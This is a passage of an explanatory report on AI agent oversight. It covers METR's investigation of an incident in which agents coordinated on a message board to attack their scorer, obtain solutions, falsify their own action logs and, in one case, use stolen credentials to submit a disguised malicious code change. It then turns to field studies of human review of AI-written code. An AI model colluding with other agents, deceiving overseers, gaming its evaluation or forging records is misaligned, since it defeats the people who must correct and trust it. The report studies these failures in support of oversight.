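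The evidence for this conclusion is good but not exact. A model examined the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it and 89 wanted solutions or other agents' transcripts, so most wanted both. When the model had to choose a main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or transcripts for about 30%. METR didn't have time to check these judgements carefully and considers the two motives hard to separate.

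The transcripts also showed that agents often knew the attack was outside their task. A few hesitated on ethical grounds, and one decided not to take part. Between three and six briefly considered alerting a person, but none did. Of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for several hours, over 90% quickly joined.

Some behaviour made sense only when the investigators read several transcripts together. Several agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances because others on the board had asked them to. Such an agent might look careless or broken in a single transcript. The investigators traced the messages to the agents that wrote and read them, and saw that it was taking a risk for the group. A laboratory that reviews transcripts one at a time could read both sides of such an exchange without connecting them.

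In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had also falsified something in the log of their own actions. Every example that METR found was a small, obvious test, but METR can't rule out that it missed better forgeries. In other investigations, people use the transcript to check a doubtful summary, but here they also had to check the transcript against records the agent was less likely to have altered.

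### How AI-assisted investigation works

METR's method was more like a detective's search than like hierarchical summarisation, which condenses everything. The investigators started with questions and had models look for passages that might answer them. Simplified, the process had four steps:

1. **Search.** An ordinary text search selected transcripts that mentioned the message board. GPT-5.6 Sol then went through them in pieces, looking for one kind of behaviour at a time, such as deceiving people. For each relevant passage, it explained what was happening, gave it a label and rated its importance from one to five. The investigators ran twelve of these sweeps over the full set.
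2. **Cluster.** Models and text-matching rules sorted messages by type and by the project they belonged to. The investigators could then follow one project over several days instead of reading 70,000 messages in order.
3. **Summarise.** An analysis agent read the highest-rated passages and some random ones, and returned to the transcripts for context. It then wrote a report on how common the behaviour was, with the most striking examples.
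4. **Check against the source.** The investigators read many of the messages and selected parts of the transcripts themselves. Where they could, they tested the models' results against facts they knew from elsewhere.

The fourth step worked best when there was a definite answer. Most actions in the transcripts had no recorded time, so an analysis agent estimated them from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. The investigators asked OpenAI for the true times of 20 actions. The ten clock readings were accurate to within seconds, and the ten estimates between them to within a few minutes. In a separate, much larger test, the worst error was about nine hours, so the times are good enough for a general chronology but not for every individual action.

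There is no such list of true answers for motives or deception, so the investigators had to judge an analysis agent's account by reading the passage themselves, which was often hard to understand without much more context. The analysis agents also produced well over a thousand pages of reports, which often failed to highlight the most important findings. Like Ruth, the investigators therefore depended on another model to decide which parts they saw.

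Several mistakes are known. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. An early sweep for deception missed the falsified logs. A later sweep found them, except for some by the agent that had started the message board.

Results also depended on how the investigators phrased the question. A strict sweep found that at least 20% of agents showed clear interest in tampering with transcripts, while looser criteria that included other kinds of tampering gave about 50%. A summary could report either number as the share of agents that wanted to tamper.

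More worryingly, GPT-5.6 Sol tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with a harmless-sounding description. The analysis agent's report did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked another analysis agent, running the same model, to review the case, it suggested that the first report might have made the behaviour sound *too* concerning.

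GPT-5.6 Sol also powered about 5% of the agents in the incident. METR saw no sign that the model lied during the analysis, but isn't confident that METR would have noticed. A model from another company would be less likely to share the same sympathies, but could still make some of the same mistakes. The investigators could also plant a few invented events in the transcripts and count how many reach the final report.

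People misread the evidence too. Until their third visit, the investigators thought a word that appeared throughout the messages referred to a phase of a project, when it was actually the name of an agent who was one of the main organisers.

METR still considers AI assistance essential, because three people couldn't have read the material in the time they had. The result is probably much better than no investigation, but some findings are more reliable than others. The count of messages comes from a file that people can search directly, while the account of the agents' goals relies heavily on one model's interpretation of another's reasoning.

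Readers of the published report see even less of the evidence than METR did. OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't public. The private version quotes more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning word for word, but OpenAI allowed METR to quote only 30 in the published version. METR paraphrased others. METR says that, except where the report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions.

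The investigation's scope excluded several questions, including how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. The investigators also couldn't run experiments on the research model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it. They can therefore describe what the agents did in July, but can't say whether the agents would have done something worse under other conditions. The Decoder reports that, for a full investigation, METR wants to be able to run the models involved, interview staff, and search the training data for similar incidents. Ideally, researchers would also retrain a model without some of that data to see whether the behaviour disappeared.

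### Why known cases are a biased sample

On the first two visits, the METR team worked with only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of the weaknesses the agents used. This is a sensible way to find relevant transcripts, but it favours behaviour that the searchers already know about.

To estimate how much was missing, METR drew 100 messages at random from the board and tried to trace their authors. Fifteen concerned the attack, and only three of these came from agents that METR could find in its set. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages about the attack and traced 25% of them. After allowing for authors the search had missed, OpenAI estimated that the transcripts covered about 30% of the activity.

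OpenAI then provided a much larger set, which included agents simply because they had used the message board. METR repeated its test and traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that produced them, and another six to a likely author. METR discovered the falsified logs only after receiving this fuller set. The investigators had learned from a random sample of 100 messages that the first set was incomplete, which they could not have learned by reading that set alone, however carefully.

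The same problem affects everything the public knows about misbehaving agents, but nobody can draw a random sample of all incidents. An incident becomes public only if a person or monitor notices it, someone investigates, and the company or an outsider reports it. The first step alone varies enormously:

| Incident | What brought it to light | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agent reaches an outside chatbot | A monitor's flag | 15 minutes |
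| Claude agents refuse parts of a task | A manual review | Three days |
| Claude model reaches a real organisation's systems during a test | A search of old transcripts after another company's disclosure | About three months |

There may be other incidents that nobody has discovered yet, so they have no delay to record. An incident can stay unknown even after a monitor has flagged it, because most flags never reach a person.

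METR keeps a public catalogue, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, of cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. It contains 44 cases so far, and 25 of them (57%) involve both deception and going beyond the task. The share among all such behaviour could be different, because reviewers may notice concealed cases less often than open ones. Suppose agents misbehave 1,000 times and conceal half of the cases. If reviewers notice 10% of the open cases and 2% of the concealed ones, they find 50 open cases and 10 concealed ones, so concealment appears in 17% of known cases although the true share is 50%.

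Publication can push the number the other way. If the company reports all ten concealed cases because they are alarming, but only one in ten of the open ones, the public hears of ten concealed cases and five open ones. Concealment then appears in 67% of published cases, although the agents' behaviour is the same in both calculations.

Investigators know that companies also have reasons to keep quiet. METR writes that it was aware during its work that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after the next serious incident. It stands by its conclusions but admits that this concern influenced some drafting and redaction decisions. Thezvi found Anthropic's August risk report moderately reassuring, assuming the company wasn't silently leaving out the worst. Readers have to make a similar assumption about a company's own survey of incidents, such as Anthropic's October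 2026 review of unintended model actions, because the company chooses what to include. Anthropic has said it will publish regular reports on its models' behaviour, with clear criteria for what it includes and when.

Reports of success have the same bias. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a developer can submit many AI-written papers to conferences and announce only those that get in. When the makers of a system called AI Scientist-v2 submitted three papers to a workshop, one scored above the acceptance threshold and two fell short. Readers can tell this because the number submitted is public. If the makers had announced only the successful paper, readers could not have known how many others had failed.

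One well-documented incident can prove that agents are able to organise an attack together or falsify their own logs, and it gives other companies something specific to search for. But estimating how often such incidents happen requires a random sample or a search of all transcripts, with a known miss rate. A company that publishes a case could therefore also report how many transcripts it searched, how it chose them, and how many similar cases it found but didn't describe.

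## Field studies of people supervising many agents

Investigators could spend a hundred hours on five agent runs because they did it once, but people who supervise agents every day have to fit the checking around their other work. Software companies keep some of the best records of how these supervisors do it. Programmers propose changes to shared code in a pull request, which a colleague normally reviews before someone merges it into the main code. Each request leaves a record of who reviewed it, what they wrote and how long it took.

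### A company that asked for twice the output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within twelve months, measured in merged pull requests. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the average active developer submitted 44.3 requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. About 90% of the requests carried the company's label for AI-written code.

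AI may not account for the whole increase. He and colleagues compared each developer with coworkers in the same months, and their main estimate of AI's effect is a factor of 1.46. That estimate is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI. But reviewers had to deal with all the extra code, whatever caused it. The typical request also grew, from 35 changed lines to 61.

The company's total requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each reviewer had about twice as many requests to handle.

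| Share of pull requests | At first | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Reviewed by an AI system | about 19% | about 84% |

People did at least as much reviewing in total as before. For every 100 requests at the start there were 310 at the end, and the number with a written human comment rose from 39 to about 65. But the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 100. The median reviewer commented on about three requests a month throughout, but silently approved twice as many at the end as at the start. Reviewers can approve silently after reading carefully and finding nothing wrong, but it is hard to believe that they found time to read twice as much code that carefully.

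The company's overall delays fell in 2026 because more requests skipped written human review. At the peak in 2025, the slowest tenth of all merged requests had taken at least 66 hours. Among requests that received a written human review, this figure peaked at 114 hours and then stayed at around 73, above its level of about 63 before the rush. Late in the study, the company began letting an automated process approve some requests.

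### What a stable revert rate can hide

The share of requests that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues regard as essentially flat. The share of reverts, requests that undo an earlier change, fell slightly. He and colleagues claim only that these figures are evidence against a sudden drop in quality, since reverts should have risen if reviewers had let through a lot of obviously broken code.

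A revert happens only if somebody notices a fault and decides to undo the change. Suppose 4% of merged changes are faulty and developers notice and undo half of them, so the revert rate is 2%. Then review gets worse and 8% of merged changes are faulty, but developers know the code less well and undo only a quarter of those. The revert rate is still 2%, but the faulty changes that remain have tripled from 2% of all changes to 6%.

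Developers can also repair a fault without undoing the change that caused it. Bug fixes per developer rose 2.6 times as developers used more AI, compared with 1.8 times for all requests, according to estimates by He and colleagues. The data don't show whether these fixes repaired old mistakes or new ones. Reassuringly, developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written request with a bug fix than with a new feature. But none of these measures would detect code that works today but is hard to maintain in two years, or an experiment that runs without errors but tests memorised answers, as in Ruth's laboratory.

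A better test would be to draw merged requests at random from before and after the change, hide their dates, and have independent reviewers look for faults in both groups.

Public code shows some of the same changes. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations, most of them AI developers, and finds that human reviewers now write fewer comments per thousand lines, even on requests with no sign of AI use. However, only 17% of requests contained traces of AI by the end, so some of the apparently human code was probably written by AI. People other than the contributor reviewed requests with traces of AI less often, by a median of 8.1 percentage points, but this gap disappears when the data are weighted by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may explain it. The review rate for contributors the paper calls "fleet operators" fell from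 about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%, but only to 40% in repositories that stayed active throughout.

Open-source projects can be even laxer. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that 79% of merged requests that a person wrote with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. The evidence is mixed, though. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) finds that projects merged agents' requests faster than people's, although the requests from four of the five agents drew more comments. At He and colleagues' company, AI-written requests also drew about 9% more human comments than similar requests and took about 20% longer from first review to merging. Reviewers there evidently still engaged with some of the agents' code, but had far more of it than they could discuss.

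### Oversight before the work begins

These records show only what happens once the code exists. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, asked developers what they do before and during an agent's work as well. They interviewed 17 people in July and August 2025, most of whom used agents every day. Twelve worked at the researchers' own company, Microsoft. The developers described four kinds of oversight:

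- **Control in advance.** They limit what an agent may do, for example with a list of things it must never delete, and keep a file of standing instructions.
- **Planning together.** They revise the agent's plan, split the task into small parts that they can test separately, and sometimes write the most important piece of code themselves.
- **Watching the agent work.** They look at its actions and reasoning, and stop it if it goes wrong.
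- **Review afterwards.** They read the code, run it, or have another model check it.

The developers talked most about reviewing agents' work after it was finished. They rarely watched agents work, because they mostly gave them small tasks and there was little to watch. When they saw a mistake, correcting the agent midway often failed, and one developer found it better to stop the agent, rewrite the instructions and start again. Reviewing was tiring because an agent might change several parts of the code while fixing one, so developers felt they had to read everything again.

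Good preparation can leave an overseer fewer problems to find later. If Ruth had told her agents on Monday to check whether any test questions appeared in the training text, she wouldn't have had to discover the memorised answers on Friday. But she would have had to think of the problem first. It is also hard to know how much to specify. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report from the research institute Data & Society, describes scientists in a computational biology laboratory who argued about this while testing agents. A short prompt left the agent to choose a method, possibly a bad one, while a detailed prompt could give away so much of the solution that the agent's success proved little. In one small trial, the agent did slightly worse with the short prompt, but the detailed one cost more to run.

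### Four shortcuts

Mitchell and colleagues took their examples of programmers' shortcuts from interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues, who describe four shortcuts and regard them as necessary adaptations to an impossible amount of reading. Dhanorkar and colleagues can't say how often the shortcuts let errors through, but examples from the biology laboratory show how the shortcuts could fail.

Judging an agent's work by its plan is a shortcut that works only if the agent follows the plan. In the biology laboratory, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The scientists expected it to calculate each fly's average speed and then average those across the group, but it used one fly to represent them all. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the result was within the allowed margin of error. Passi and Singh quote a description of the work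 as "numerically right but methodologically wrong". Someone who had approved a sensible plan and then checked only the final number would have accepted it.

The agent's result in the same case had passed an automated check, which shows the limits of trusting work because it passes its tests. One developer in the interviews suggested that people could ignore the code entirely if they took full responsibility for the tests. People would then oversee the tests instead of the code, which would fail if the agent wrote the tests and repeated its own misunderstanding in them.

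Developers also skim, which works for faults that a reviewer knows how to recognise at a glance. In the biology laboratory, the lead researcher could sometimes spot a problem from a graph of a walking fly's leg movements. The left and right legs move alternately, so something was wrong if the two lines didn't alternate. But an agent that moved data between two programming languages could shift every label by one video frame, because one language counts from zero and the other from one, and the graph would still look plausible.

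Developers trust agents more in areas unfamiliar to the developers themselves. One had published a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. They had reviewed every line but said, "I'm not a judge of Go, but it works." Another developer gave the same task to two agents and felt more confident if the agents agreed, but agreement helps only if the agents don't make the same mistakes.

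The developers used shortcuts only for some work. One let agents "run wild" on prototypes, while another read and approved every line of serious software because colleagues would later ask exactly how it worked. Agents in an AI research team often work much longer than the agents these developers described in their interviews, so their overseers would probably need shortcuts more.

### What scientists want to check themselves

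Scientists seem less willing to accept a plan or a passed test. Ai2, a non-profit AI institute, interviewed 17 researchers in the natural, applied and social sciences for *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, published in November 2026. Several said they checked AI-generated answers against the original publications instead of accepting a summary. They worried about subtle errors in confident answers, and about tools that find only the studies supporting a favoured hypothesis.

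Ai2 concludes that researchers may also need to know which sources an agent left out, whether it used the method they asked for, and which files it opened. It says scientists' trust depends on validation, privacy, objectivity, accountability and transparency. By these standards, a correct result could still be unacceptable if the agent had read confidential data to get it.

The contrast with the developers may be smaller than it looks. Dhanorkar and colleagues asked people how they oversaw agents at work, while Ai2 also asked what safeguards they would need, and people generally say they need more checks than they carry out when busy. Both groups are also small. The scientists' checks differ in how much they can find. A scientist can catch a false claim about a cited paper by opening it, but has to search the literature independently to discover that the agent ignored a contrary study.

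Checking how an agent reached its answer can take a long time even for a trivial task. Passi and Singh describe a system of five agents that had to find the two birth cities of American presidents that are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages in a log of 7,230 words, and most people would find it quicker to look up the cities than to read the log.

### Waiting for a person

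If people at AI companies checked everything that these scientists want to check, their agents would spend a lot of time waiting, as they already do. Anthropic's October estimate is that a session with Claude spends around 80% of its time waiting, or about 48 minutes in an average hour.

The 48-minute figure doesn't show what the person was doing. They may have been studying the code, writing the next instruction, helping another agent or eating lunch. The time could therefore be wasted, as an engineer who wants faster research will see it, or a chance for a person to read the work before the agent continues, as an overseer will see it. By Amdahl's law, such delays matter more as agents speed up.

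Suppose a researcher runs four of these sessions and deals with one at a time. Each gets at most 15 minutes of attention an hour, so nobody is looking at it for at least 33 of the 48 minutes it spends waiting. If five of those 15 minutes go to writing instructions, ten remain for checking. With eight sessions, each gets at most seven and a half minutes and probably waits even longer. More waiting can therefore mean less oversight of each agent.

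A company would lose no review by cutting the waiting time when nobody is looking at the agent's changes. But it would first have to find out how much of the waiting time that is, for example by recording whether people opened the changes and what they corrected or rejected.

People are also letting agents work longer between inputs, which gives them fewer natural occasions to notice a mistake. Anthropic measured how long Claude Code worked before handing control back to the user, across all interactive users. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes by early January 2026. It grew steadily instead of jumping with each new model, which suggests that people's growing trust was part of the reason.

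OpenAI defines its "research intern" as one that does well-defined research tasks under human direction. OpenAI reports that people had to step in at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, but this figure is similarly ambiguous.

An intervention could be anything from supplying a missing file to catching an error that would have ruined the study. If nobody intervened, the agent may have done everything right, or nobody may have checked its work. The figure also leaves out failed tasks, including any that a person could have saved. If the share of tasks with an intervention falls next year, OpenAI could find out why by having experts examine a random sample of the tasks that agents finished alone.

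### Does supervising agents erode skill?

Both figures could get worse if people gradually lose the ability to judge agents' work. Mitchell and colleagues argue that this is already happening, and that "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, but the operator still has to take over in the rare cases that need the most skill.

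Their argument has four steps, and the evidence gets weaker after the first:

1. *People who use agents practise the underlying work less.* This is well supported. At He and colleagues' company, AI wrote most of the code by the end, and a developer in Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviews struggled to make a change as small as a font size because an agent had written the program. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it.
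2. *With less practice, they lose skills.* Mitchell and colleagues cite research on several kinds of automation, along with people's own reports of losing skills. They also cite early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. That measures what happens while people use the model, not whether they later become worse at recognising a bad essay.
3. *They then miss more faults in agents' work.* For overseers of AI research this is an inference, and it is hard to separate from overload. Reviewers at He and colleagues' company commented on a smaller share of requests, but they also had twice as many to review, which could explain the change without any loss of skill.
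4. *Agents learn from careless approvals.* If a company trains agents on what tired people accept, the agents may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim. The experiment by Wen, Zhong and colleagues, in which training on human approval made people accept more wrong answers, supports part of this. It didn't test whether the reviewers had lost any skill.

Samir Passi is an author of this argument, the interviews with developers and the Data & Society report, so agreement among the three isn't independent confirmation.

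Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise, and that agents are changing too fast for people to adjust. People who review code all day may also become better at reviewing it, even as they become worse at writing it. A company could find out by randomly assigning some engineers to do part of their work without agents for a year, then testing everyone on the same planted flaws.

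Beginners, by contrast, may never acquire the skills. Ruth understands why memorised answers spoil an arithmetic test partly because she used to run such tests herself. An early-career biologist told Ai2 about deliberately limiting AI use while learning skills to teach to future students. An essay summarised in The Hastings Center's *AI Agents Are Transforming Scientific Research* warns that automating routine tasks could weaken the training of scientists, and suggests that institutions may need specialists in validating AI-assisted work.

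### Changing the tools and the workplace

Mitchell and colleagues list more than twenty remedies, and Passi and Singh add recommendations for the companies that build agents and the organisations that use them. Neither group tested its proposals, though earlier experiments support a few of them.

| Proposed change | Purpose | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers record a judgement before they see the agent's | Prevents anchoring | Similar measures reduced acceptance of wrong AI advice, but people disliked them |
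| Reviewers click on part of a result to see the steps behind it | Makes checking easier | Explanations helped people check an AI system's routes through hard mazes |
| Managers plant errors in agents' work | Reveals lapses in attention | Airports and clinical laboratories use comparable tests |
| Staff regularly work without AI | Preserves skills | Proposed, not tested |
| Reviewers take breaks and rotate between tasks | Limits fatigue | Proposed for agents, not tested |

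Another proposal is to watch for signs that reviewers have stopped paying attention, such as approving complex work as quickly as simple work. Data from He and colleagues show that the choice of measure matters a great deal. At their company, AI-written requests took longer to get from first review to merging, so an alarm based on that time would not have gone off. The rise in approvals without comment would have triggered one. But if managers began to judge reviewers by their comments, reviewers could write more of them. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge this danger and also warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance.

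Other proposed changes concern incentives. Mitchell and colleagues want companies to separate reviewers from those who benefit when work passes, and to drop targets that discourage careful checking. The company in He and colleagues' study had such a target: engineers had to double their number of merged requests, so questioning a colleague's request could delay that colleague's progress. He and colleagues recommend that companies also set targets for how much code people review and how thoroughly, and decide in advance which changes can go ahead without human review.

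Passi and Singh add that reviewers need the authority to act on what they find. An organisation should specify who can stop an agent, withdraw its access or order a rerun, and count this as part of that person's job. Otherwise the person nominally in charge may be blamed for a failure they had no time or power to prevent.

A company could test many of these changes without stopping work by introducing a change to one team at a time, in random order. It could plant the same kinds of flaws throughout and compare how many each team caught before and after the change. The random order would avoid the main weakness of He and colleagues' study, in which developers chose when to start using AI.
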